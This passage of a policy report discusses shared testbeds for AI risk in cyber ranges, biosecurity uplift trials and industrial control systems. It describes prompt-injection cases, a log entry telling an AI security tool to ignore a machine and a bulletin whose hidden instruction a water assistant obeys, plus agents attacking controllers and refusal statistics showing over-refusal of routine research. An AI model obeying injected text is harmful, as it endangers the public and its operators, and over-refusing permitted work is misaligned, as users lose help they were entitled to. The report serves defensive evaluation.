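Such a rule would also have to fix the number of runs. Suppose a model crosses a threshold by completing at least five runs out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 30% would cross it by luck 15% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would miss it 38% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred runs would come to roughly $17,000, which is small compared with the cost of spending five months building the network. This gives governments a good reason to share ranges.

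The benefits agency's security staff could use the scale to set priorities by comparing their network with the ranges that models have beaten. If the network has old software and shared administrator passwords, it resembles The Last Ones, and the agency should fix those weaknesses at once because several models can already exploit them. If it resembles Zero Energy, the agency may have a little more time before criminals can freely use a model that can beat that range.

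UK AISI reported in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap holds, an open-weight model of similar skill would arrive between March and June 2027, and no company could switch the model's safeguards back on or ban the people misusing it. This estimate does not come from Zero Energy, so the agency should treat the dates as a planning assumption rather than a forecast.

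The NCSC has already based advice on the December result. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day, it told organisations that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus". It wants them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Both are sensible precautions, but the range supports the first only weakly, because the models started with a foothold inside the network. It is better evidence for limiting what an intruder can reach from one compromised machine.

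Estimating risk requires more information than a model's position on the scale. To get from a range result to expected losses, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would use the model to attack, how often they would try, and how much each successful attack would cost the victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), by researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI and other organisations, applies a quantitative method to AI-enabled attacks.

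### When every strong model finishes

When every strong model completes a range, success rates can no longer rank them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but the newer model's median successful run cost 61% less and took 64% less time. Measuring cost and time can keep a range useful for longer, although both partly reflect prices and computing speed rather than skill.

Puzzles had the same problem earlier. In the international network's hacking exercise, one agent solved about 10% of the puzzles in Cybench. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Mythos has since become the first model to complete every task in that benchmark.

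When models reach the top score on a test, testers usually make a harder one, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The drop could mean that the new flaws are harder to exploit, or that the model had seen the old ones in training. Testers could investigate by running both versions on older models, trained before any of the flaws became public. If those models also did much worse on the new version, the new flaws are probably harder.

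Testers can link an old test to a new one by running the same models on both. On the scale that the British and American testers used for Kimi K3, each 400-point increase in a model's rating multiplies its odds of success by ten, and a model rated level with a task succeeds half the time. Suppose a reference model completes an old range in 50% of its runs and a new one in 10%. Its odds of success are even on the old range and 1 to 9 on the new one, so the new range is 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 380 points, harder. A later model that completes the new range 90% of the time is rated another 380 points above that range. Testers can then place the later model about 760 points above the reference model, even if it never attempts the old range.

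Zero Energy has no such link yet. One model failed every time and two succeeded every time, so none of their success rates can fix the range's position. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which places it at least about 180 points above the range but sets no upper limit. UK AISI acknowledges that it cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

Testers could fill the gap by scoring partial progress, as they do on The Last Ones, or by building versions of Zero Energy with fewer defences until GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes succeeds. They would also need reference models that never change. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3 are the safest choice because a testbed can keep its own copy, whereas a company can change or retire a model it hosts.

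### Can an agency's own AI tools be turned against it?

None of these scores measures whether AI makes an agency's own network easier to attack. Suppose the benefits agency installs an AI security tool that reads system logs and can disable accounts or disconnect machines. An intruder tries to log in with a "username" that is actually an instruction to ignore activity from a certain machine. The login fails, but the text is recorded in the log, where the tool reads it. If the tool follows the instruction, the intruder has manipulated it without defeating any of the agency's ordinary defences.

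To measure whether an AI security tool helps intruders more than it hinders them, testers would have to install it on a cyber range with its real permissions and attack the network with the tool on and then off. If intruders get further when the tool is on, the agency is safer without it. The testers should also count how often it locks out innocent staff.

False alarms help explain why defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned of this gap in September. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server. But if the benefits agency's tool disconnects the payment server by mistake, thousands of people may not get their money. On a range, the agency can find out how often the tool would make that mistake before giving it permission to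 act.

Agencies can also use models' offensive skills for defence. In July 2026, UK AISI published a case study in which its engineers had frontier models search the institute's research platform for misconfigurations. The benefits agency could have a model attack a copy of its network in the same way, then close any attack routes it found.

Live defenders would add a penalty for being noticed, which The Last Ones lacks. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of 32 steps, they would notice about 80% of attacks before the last step, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours would often leave them time to respond. An agent that tried to avoid attention might have to work more slowly or give up its easiest routes.

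Some evidence suggests that this would restore differences between models or expose a common weakness. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on isolated network attack challenges, but they scored only 52% and 51% on evading detection.

Human defenders make a test harder to repeat. One team may be better than another, and a team that has seen an attack once will recognise it the next time. A shared testbed could use a fixed version of an automated defender for scores that need to be comparable, and occasionally bring in a new human team to check whether the automated defender is too easy to fool. UK AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy was a step towards them, but had nobody responding to incidents.

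### Do ranges exaggerate the danger, or hide some of it?

Critics can reasonably object that a cyber range without defenders makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and Irregular's results on evasion support them. UK AISI's decision to switch off safeguards also supports them, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate is relevant to what the public can do with the model, but not to what a thief could do with an unguarded copy.

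Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch, as Epoch AI noted in a review of the evidence. This argument has since weakened. As late as 22 September, Martin reported no rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which companies were issuing software patches. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

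Real networks may also lack the defenders that critics assume. When models reached outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026, they mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, and some victims did not notice.

Other features of a range can make models look less dangerous than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more. A well-funded attacker can pay for more tokens, give the model specialised tools and internet access, and have a human expert step in when it gets stuck. UK AISI therefore describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is fair for what the models can do on that network with more help, but an alert security team could still lower the success rate. The small size of the range could distort the result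 in either direction, because a larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to search.

Neither objection justifies adjusting every score by a fixed amount. Testers could measure both effects by running the same model on the same network with and without defenders, and with small and large budgets. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for Zero Energy.

The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn used cheap open models and freely available hacking software, and exploited no new kinds of weakness. An agency deciding what to fix this month may therefore learn more from The Last Ones, which the best models have already beaten, than from Zero Energy.

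## What would shared tests change in biosecurity?

Testers can build a network and let a model try to take it over, but they cannot safely run an equivalent test in biosecurity. If volunteers used a chatbot to try to make a dangerous pathogen, any success would create the danger that the test was meant to prevent. Testers therefore rely on indirect measures that they hope track the danger, such as exam answers, written plans or the work of beginners in a supervised laboratory.

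### What stands in for the real thing

| Stand-in | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model knows the facts or can work them out | Whether a person could put the answers to use |
| Laboratory troubleshooting on paper | The model can give advice that once required an experienced colleague | Whether a beginner could describe the problem well enough to get that advice |
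| Planning tasks that experts grade | People write better plans with AI | Whether anybody could carry out the plan |
| Trials that compare people with and without AI | The AI caused the difference | Whether the result holds for other people and newer models |
| Supervised laboratory work with harmless materials | The advice works with real equipment and unpractised hands | Whether the same people could get materials, avoid detection and join the steps together |

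A single study can combine several of these. Models do best on the first two. In 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting benchmark, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

A score like that describes the model, but a risk assessment also needs to describe the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a test of dangerous abilities should establish, including the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor can already do, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Knowledge questions cover little of this, so researchers have turned to trials with people.

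### Three trials with beginners

The strongest recent evidence comes from three trials published in 2026. One of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

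*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people worked without human guidance on tasks that model virus production, using a virus not known to cause disease. A random half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models with their safety filters off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

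*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a planning trial of an unreleased Amazon model. The trial had 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, 139 of them in biology. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | Effect, with 95% interval |
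|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | About 5% accuracy | About 17% accuracy | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, all core laboratory tasks | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | 0.79 times as likely to finish (0.24–2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, typical laboratory task | Pooled estimate | Pooled estimate | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74–2.62) |
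| Gupta and colleagues, biology plans | Graded plans | Graded plans | No gain that met the preset bar |

The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the common description of the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. If the participants had started at 50%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

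Beginners using AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the virology test they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for beginners without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so their scores show what beginners with AI can now match, but not what experts with AI could do. On most of the benchmarks with a comparison, the best model working alone scored higher than beginners using AI, which suggests that the beginners could have got more out of the models.

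The planning trial counted a gain as "material" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. The finding of "no material uplift" in biology is therefore weaker than a finding of no uplift. The experts' grades are also forecasts that no one can check, because nobody could carry out the plans.

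### Do benchmark scores predict anything in a laboratory?

In 2025, biologists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core laboratory tasks, but far fewer in both groups did. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not tell when a model was wrong or think of the right follow-up question. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

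But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

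*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded, so poor laboratory technique looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the practical work with a combination of materials and a method that could succeed, so the success rate for the practical part was 12 out of 29 (41%).

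The models had often given bad advice at the planning step, but the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer made those mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore less reassuring about current models. Better advice would not necessarily have helped 41% of all participants succeed, because the 29 who planned correctly may also have been the most skilled in the laboratory.

Other SecureBio scientists go further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). Yet SecureBio, which writes many of the benchmarks in question, acknowledged in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question". Stephen Turner, a data scientist who spent years in biodefence, explains in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks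 and Real-World Risk* (2026) that he made the gap between scores and risk the main theme of a literature review.

The most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. Nobody appears to have published a trial of that size using them.

### DualChem, a test the government asked for

The nearest example of a shared test commissioned by a government is DualChem, a chemistry test. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI under a research agreement announced in February 2025. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

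DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, with answers that could serve a good or bad purpose, rather than openly malicious requests. Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error for one model is about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

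More worryingly, models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use risk was, and they usually answered questions even when they flagged them as potentially dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Much of this approach would work in biology. The government can choose the subject and make the policy decisions while a contractor writes the questions, and both can keep the questions from developers. Scoring a model's warning separately from its answer would also work, and would show whether the model missed a danger or flagged it but continued.

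The accuracy score would transfer less well. Chemical harm is mostly limited by how much of a substance somebody makes and releases, whereas a pathogen can spread by itself. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* accepts this difference but argues that chemistry deserves separate attention. A biology test therefore has to give special weight to a small number of extremely dangerous topics, because an average over 600 questions would obscure the results on them. FedScoop also reports results only for models, not for people using them, and without a human comparison group those results cannot establish uplift in either field.

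SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark addresses the problem of averages by sorting 542 biology prompts into three tiers: topics that models should refuse, topics for verified researchers only, and topics that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows why a single test at launch is not enough. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57%.

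Refusals matter to government buyers too, since a public health agency needs an assistant that helps its own biologists. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, reports tests of 16 combinations of model and software. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine research tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, so an agency that looked only at the number of refusals could buy a product both unhelpful and unsafe.

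### What a shared testbed could add

A common human baseline would be the biggest improvement. All three trials tested "novices" but selected them differently. Gupta and colleagues required biology participants to have passed at least one relevant college course, Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and Zhang and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of their backgrounds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that "uplift" also has several meanings. Some researchers use it for any improvement in performance, and others mainly for improvements that could increase risk.

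A testbed could recruit three standing groups, such as beginners, biology graduates and practising specialists, and give each the same tasks, time and training. The comparison groups would need updating because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. The trials had to block or avoid these answers, so their "internet only" groups searched in a way that is becoming rare.

Trials are also expensive, and sharing would spread the cost. The laboratory trial used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, but its groups had only 76 and 77 people. Researchers would need about 430 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. Few agencies or companies would pay for a trial of that size alone. Testing several models together would reduce the number of participants needed, because the models could share a comparison group. With 75 people per group,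 testing four models in one trial would take 375 participants, compared with 600 for four separate trials.

Even a large trial soon becomes outdated. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and newer models were available by the time its results appeared in February 2026. A testbed could keep the participants' questions and put them to each new model to check inexpensively whether the advice had improved, although only a new trial could show whether people would act on it.

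The same laboratory sessions could also measure accidents. Most assessments have focused on deliberate misuse, according to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, but AI may also lead more inexperienced people to attempt ambitious work. Supervisors could record unsafe handling in both groups at little extra cost to learn whether AI makes beginners more careful or just more confident.

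Some test material is too sensitive for most evaluators to hold. A leaked biology question with its expert answer could stay dangerous for decades, whereas a leaked trap letter helps a fraudster only until somebody fixes the assistant. A testbed could let vetted staff run the items and give everybody else only scores by category. It could also use unpublished results, which no model could have seen. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test from the system card, in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the results supported.

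### Testing specialised biology models

Many biologists use AI models that predict protein structures or design new molecules. Unlike chatbots, most of these models learn mainly from biological data. A Biden-era executive order, since rescinded, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin, 2025). Questions like DualChem's cannot test a model that takes in one protein sequence and returns another, and NIST's genome task measures only accuracy.

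Testers can measure how well a tool performs on harmless examples that need the same skill as dangerous ones, and how hard its safeguards are to remove. UK AISI took the second approach with open protein models whose developers had left selected data out of training. The institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that this filtering weakened the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that further training could undo its effect. A shared test could keep a funding agency from mistaking filtering for a permanent safeguard.

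Some developers of biological AI tools withhold them or publish only part of their design. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether AI coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool offers less protection.

General models are also starting to do the work of specialist models. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) had models predict the next building block in little-studied proteins, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model in the comparison. Agents may also coordinate several biological tools throughout a project, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A testbed that examined the chatbot and the protein tool separately could pass both and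 miss what they can do together.

### Who could supply what

The US government already has most of the necessary partners in its TRAINS taskforce. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biomedical research, so it is well placed to identify which specialised models its researchers depend on and which need testing first. The Department of Energy's national laboratories could store sensitive test items and host supervised experiments. These roles would suit the agencies' expertise, but no public plan assigns them.

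Outside groups have done most of the published work. SecureBio writes benchmarks that all the leading developers have cited, and RAND contributes research on trial methods and policy. Their independence from developers is useful because much of the evidence has industry connections. Amazon staff helped run the trial of Amazon's model, and the industry's Frontier Model Forum partly funded the laboratory trial, although the Forum had no authority over its design.

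The government has been looking for a common approach to assessing specialised models since at least 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute asked the public how to do it. In its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called for guidance on which models were likely to have dangerous abilities. NIH and the laboratories would need that guidance before dividing up the testing.

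### From a score to a risk estimate

Suppose an analyst believes that, without AI, untrained attackers would succeed once in 1,000 years. This number is invented, and nobody has a good one. If the gain on computer tasks carried over fully to attacks, the estimate with AI would be once in about 290 years. Using the laboratory trial's central estimate instead, it would be once in about 700 years, with an interval from once in 380 years to once in 1,350.

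The choice between the two trials therefore changes the central estimate by a factor of about 2.4. That is enough to affect a decision about safeguards, but the original guess of 1,000 years could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Uplift trials can help estimate how much AI changes the risk, but they provide little information about how large the risk was to begin with. They also cannot measure whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers assign everyone a task.

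The three trials excluded trained people, who may account for more of the risk than beginners. If there is one trained person for every hundred beginners among would-be attackers, but each is a thousand times as likely to succeed, trained people account for ten times as much risk. Raising their success rate by 20% would then add twice as much risk as doubling the beginners' rate. People with some university training may also gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026).

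Officials do not have to settle how large the risk is before acting on a test. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes "if-then" rules for specialised models that link each dangerous ability to a response chosen in advance. Amazon's trial shows how such a rule can work. Amazon's model crossed the preset threshold in one area, radiological weapons, so the company retrained it and strengthened its filters. When the company repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold.

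## What would shared tests change in critical infrastructure?

Testers can measure harm more directly in infrastructure than in biosecurity, because an AI system can drain a simulated water tower without affecting anyone's water supply. But waterworks, power stations and hospitals vary so much that it is hard to know which of them a result applies to.

### When software moves pumps and switches

Power, water, transport and health services rely on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. If the benefits assistant changes the wrong bank details, staff can correct the file and repay the money, but nobody can undo the injuries caused by a train collision or a power cut in an intensive care ward.

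Nine cyber agencies in seven countries wrote the main joint advice on putting AI into these systems, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They warn that much of the equipment is old and lacks standard data formats, and that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. A model that takes 30 seconds to answer would do no harm at a water tower that takes hours to empty, but an electricity grid can become unstable within seconds.

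Operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment, to look for early signs of a fault, and language models in the business offices, sometimes on data copied out of the control network. Manufacturers are starting to blur this division by selling control devices with AI built in, so a utility could acquire AI just by replacing a worn-out part. Some of these devices may need an internet connection.

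Testing on live equipment is also riskier in critical infrastructure. The benefits agency can switch its assistant off for a morning to see how staff cope, but a waterworks that did the same could cut off a town's water.

### Real controllers, simulated water

Many plants use programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a control program and send commands to pumps or valves. An industrial testbed connects these controllers, or software copies of them, to real or simulated machinery.

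Simulating everything is the safest option. In *PowerRange*, Bader, Wagner and Serror describe a simulated electricity grid on which human operators practise dealing with cyberattacks. At the other extreme, Computer Weekly reports that the SANS Institute, a training organisation, supplied a working power generation system for NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise so that 16 teams could defend real equipment under live attack.

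National laboratories also have real machinery. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026), published by Sandia National Laboratories, describes METL, a facility at Argonne National Laboratory that reproduces conditions in a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor at up to 1,200°F (about 650°C). Researchers use its sensors, industrial controllers and separate office and control networks to help develop AI that detects signs of an attack.

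Such detectors need long tests on normal operation. A detector that checks a plant every minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks would raise about 525 false alarms a year. If the plant had five real faults a year, 99% of the alarms would be false, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

A compromise called hardware in the loop combines real controllers with simulated machinery. For example, a program calculates the water level in a simulated tank and sends it to the controller as if it came from a sensor. The controller responds by switching a pump on or off, and the program calculates the next level. Because the tank is simulated, testers can overflow it hundreds of times without causing a flood.

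*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test AI agents as attackers. It connected four commercial controllers to four simulated tank and heating processes. Agents built on five models had network access to a controller and a harmful goal, such as overheating a vessel, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which values mattered. An attack succeeded only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

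| How far the agent got | Runs, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Never read any data from the controller | 98 |
| Read data, but changed nothing connected to the process | 5 |
| Changed a value connected to the process, without lasting harm | 62 |
| Caused lasting harm | 75 |

If the researchers had counted every change to a connected value as a success, they would have reported a success rate of 57% instead of 31%. An intruder who controls the computers on an office network, such as the one in UK AISI's Zero Energy range, has largely succeeded. But in a plant, the control program may overwrite the intruder's change, or a safety cut-out may reverse its effect.

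The researchers also checked the testbed. Before using any combination of controller and process, they confirmed that it ran for an hour without trouble when no agent was present, and that their own script could cause the harm, so if an agent failed, it was not because the task was impossible. They reset the equipment after every run and verified the reset, because a value left behind by one agent could have helped or hindered the next.

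The best model, GPT 5.5, succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the others managed between 5 and 15. Newer models would probably do better. But the agents started with a connection to the controller, which many real attackers would have to obtain first, and no staff were watching the simulated plant.

Researchers have also tested AI as the operator. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), 88% of the process sequences that language-model agents generated ran successfully on an automation system. Another measure was whether the agent's command matched a reference answer, which is convenient but leaves out what the machinery does next. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes agents that controlled two heaters. Results on the real heaters were hard to reproduce because room conditions and delays varied, so the researchers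 also used an emulated version, which they paused for 30 seconds at a time while the model planned. Emulation made the experiment repeatable, but a real plant keeps running while the model plans.

The US government's TRAINS taskforce could bring some of this work together. Its founding members include the Idaho, Sandia and Pacific Northwest laboratories, according to NIST. The taskforce does not appear to have published any test of AI on industrial equipment.

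### Plenty of advice, fewer rules

The nine agencies' guidance is advice. It recommends testing in stages, starting with simple simulations that testers can repeat quickly, then moving to more realistic equipment outside the live plant. Operators should test on the live plant only after enough testing elsewhere. CISA and its partners also recommend:

- limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision
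- sending data out to the AI instead of giving it permanent access to the control network
- setting thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation
- negotiating contracts that let the operator disable AI features and require the supplier to report signs that its AI can give bad advice

NIST is working on more detailed advice. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that would allow for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources. The guide would help operators tell suppliers what they need, including AI that fails safely. NIST has invited operators and suppliers in every sector to comment. *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* (Rozen and Godoy, May 2026) reported that government scientists were also writing guidelines to help infrastructure providers, such as communications and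 emergency services, test their AI systems.

Binding rules on AI testing are narrower. OMB's rules for high-impact AI apply to federal agencies, so they could cover a federal dam but not a town's water company. The cybersecurity directives that Executive Order 14409 requested from CISA also apply to federal systems. Operators must still follow their sector's existing safety and cybersecurity regulations, and CISA warns that AI may not meet the safety standards. It also says that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT. A utility may therefore have to show that its pumps are safe even though there is no agreed way to test the AI that recommends their settings.

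### Testing a water utility's assistant

Suppose a utility supplies a town of 12,000 people, who use a steady 100 cubic metres of water an hour. (The numbers are invented.) Its water tower holds 1,200 cubic metres, enough for 12 hours. The water is 6 metres deep when the tower is full, and the bottom of the tank is 12 metres above the taps of 400 homes on a hill.

Each metre of height adds about 0.098 bar of pressure. If the water is *d* metres deep, the hill homes get 0.098 × (12 + *d*) bar, ignoring friction in the pipes, or about 1.76 bar when the tower is full. The pressure falls to the utility's minimum of 1.5 bar when the tower is 55% full.

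Under the old control rule, a pump starts when the water level in the tower falls to 80% and stops when it reaches 95%. The new AI assistant recommends a pumping schedule that uses cheaper electricity and sometimes lets the level fall to 70%. An operator approves the schedule and goes home. If the level falls to 25%, a separate alarm calls the operator, who arrives an hour later and starts both pumps, which together add 300 cubic metres an hour.

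The testers connect a controller of the same type to a simulated tower and run three tests. They repeat each test with the old rule as a baseline.

**A corrupted sensor reading.** The level sensor sticks at 90% while the pumps are off. Because the tower appears nearly full, the assistant recommends leaving the pumps off. The real level falls below 55% after 4.2 hours and sets off the alarm after 7.8. By the time the operator has arrived and refilled the tower to 55%, the hill homes have had low pressure for 6.9 hours.

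Every recommendation was correct for the reading the assistant received, so a test that compared its answers with a reference could give it full marks. The old rule would have failed in the same way, so the assistant added no harm here, but it could have prevented some. With the pumps off, the tower's level should fall by about eight percentage points an hour, so a reading that stays at 90% is suspicious.

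A fake maintenance bulletin contains a hidden instruction to treat the water tower as full at 60%. The assistant obeys, and at first nobody notices, because the homes on the hill still get 1.53 bar of pressure. But the tower now holds only 7.2 hours of water, so when the testers simulate a nine-hour power cut, the town has no water for 1.8 hours. Under the old rule, the tower would have held at least 9.6 hours of water. Testers who measured only the pressure on an ordinary day would have recorded no harm.

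**Loss of the AI service.** The supplier's servers fail when the tower is at 70% and the pumps are off until electricity is cheaper. The controller keeps following the last command it received, so the pumps stay off. The hill homes again have low pressure for 6.9 hours, assuming the operator still knows how to run the pumps by hand. CISA warns that staff who depend on AI can lose such skills. If the operator could not start the pumps, the tower would be empty three hours after the alarm.

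| Test | Harm under the old rule | Harm with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck level sensor | 400 homes with low pressure for 6.9 hours | The same |
| Hidden instruction, then a nine-hour power cut | None without water | 12,000 people without water for 1.8 hours |
| Loss of the AI service | None | 400 homes with low pressure for 6.9 hours |

The utility can prevent the last two failures by programming the controller to start a pump at 80% and stop it at 95%, whatever the assistant recommends. This would reduce the electricity savings because the assistant could no longer let the tower drain to 70%. The stuck sensor needs a separate remedy, such as an alarm when the reading does not match pump activity.

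### Who gets the strongest models early?

Some operators may also get help from models that are not yet public. The Congressional Research Service cites critical infrastructure companies as an example of the "trusted partners" that may receive covered frontier models early under Executive Order 14409.

Selective access began before the framework was ready. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, and Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

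Until then, both companies had chosen their own early users, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House did not approve companies' AI releases, but that leaves open who chooses the early users. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* had already described a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics.

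The main complaint is that there are no public criteria for becoming a partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager for the status but nobody outside the administration clearly understood the programme. A utility that wants to qualify cannot tell whether it needs better security, more customers or more staff. OpenAI does publish terms for its own government access programme, and says approved users may do authorised defensive work, including on "government-validated protected infrastructure".

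The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. For a water company, these might include how many people depend on it, whether it can keep the model secure, and whether it can fix the flaws it finds. A small utility might meet only the first of these criteria.

The executive order offers such utilities help with getting cybersecurity tools. It also offers them a clearinghouse, where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. But the Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would pay for either. CISA's role is also uncertain. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project.

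### What could a small utility learn from a shared test?

Suppose a second town wants the same pump assistant but has only two operators and no test equipment. The town could learn much about the product from a shared test, including whether the assistant follows instructions hidden in documents, detects a stuck sensor, and hands back control when its service fails. Before buying, the town could ask the supplier to correct any faults the test found.

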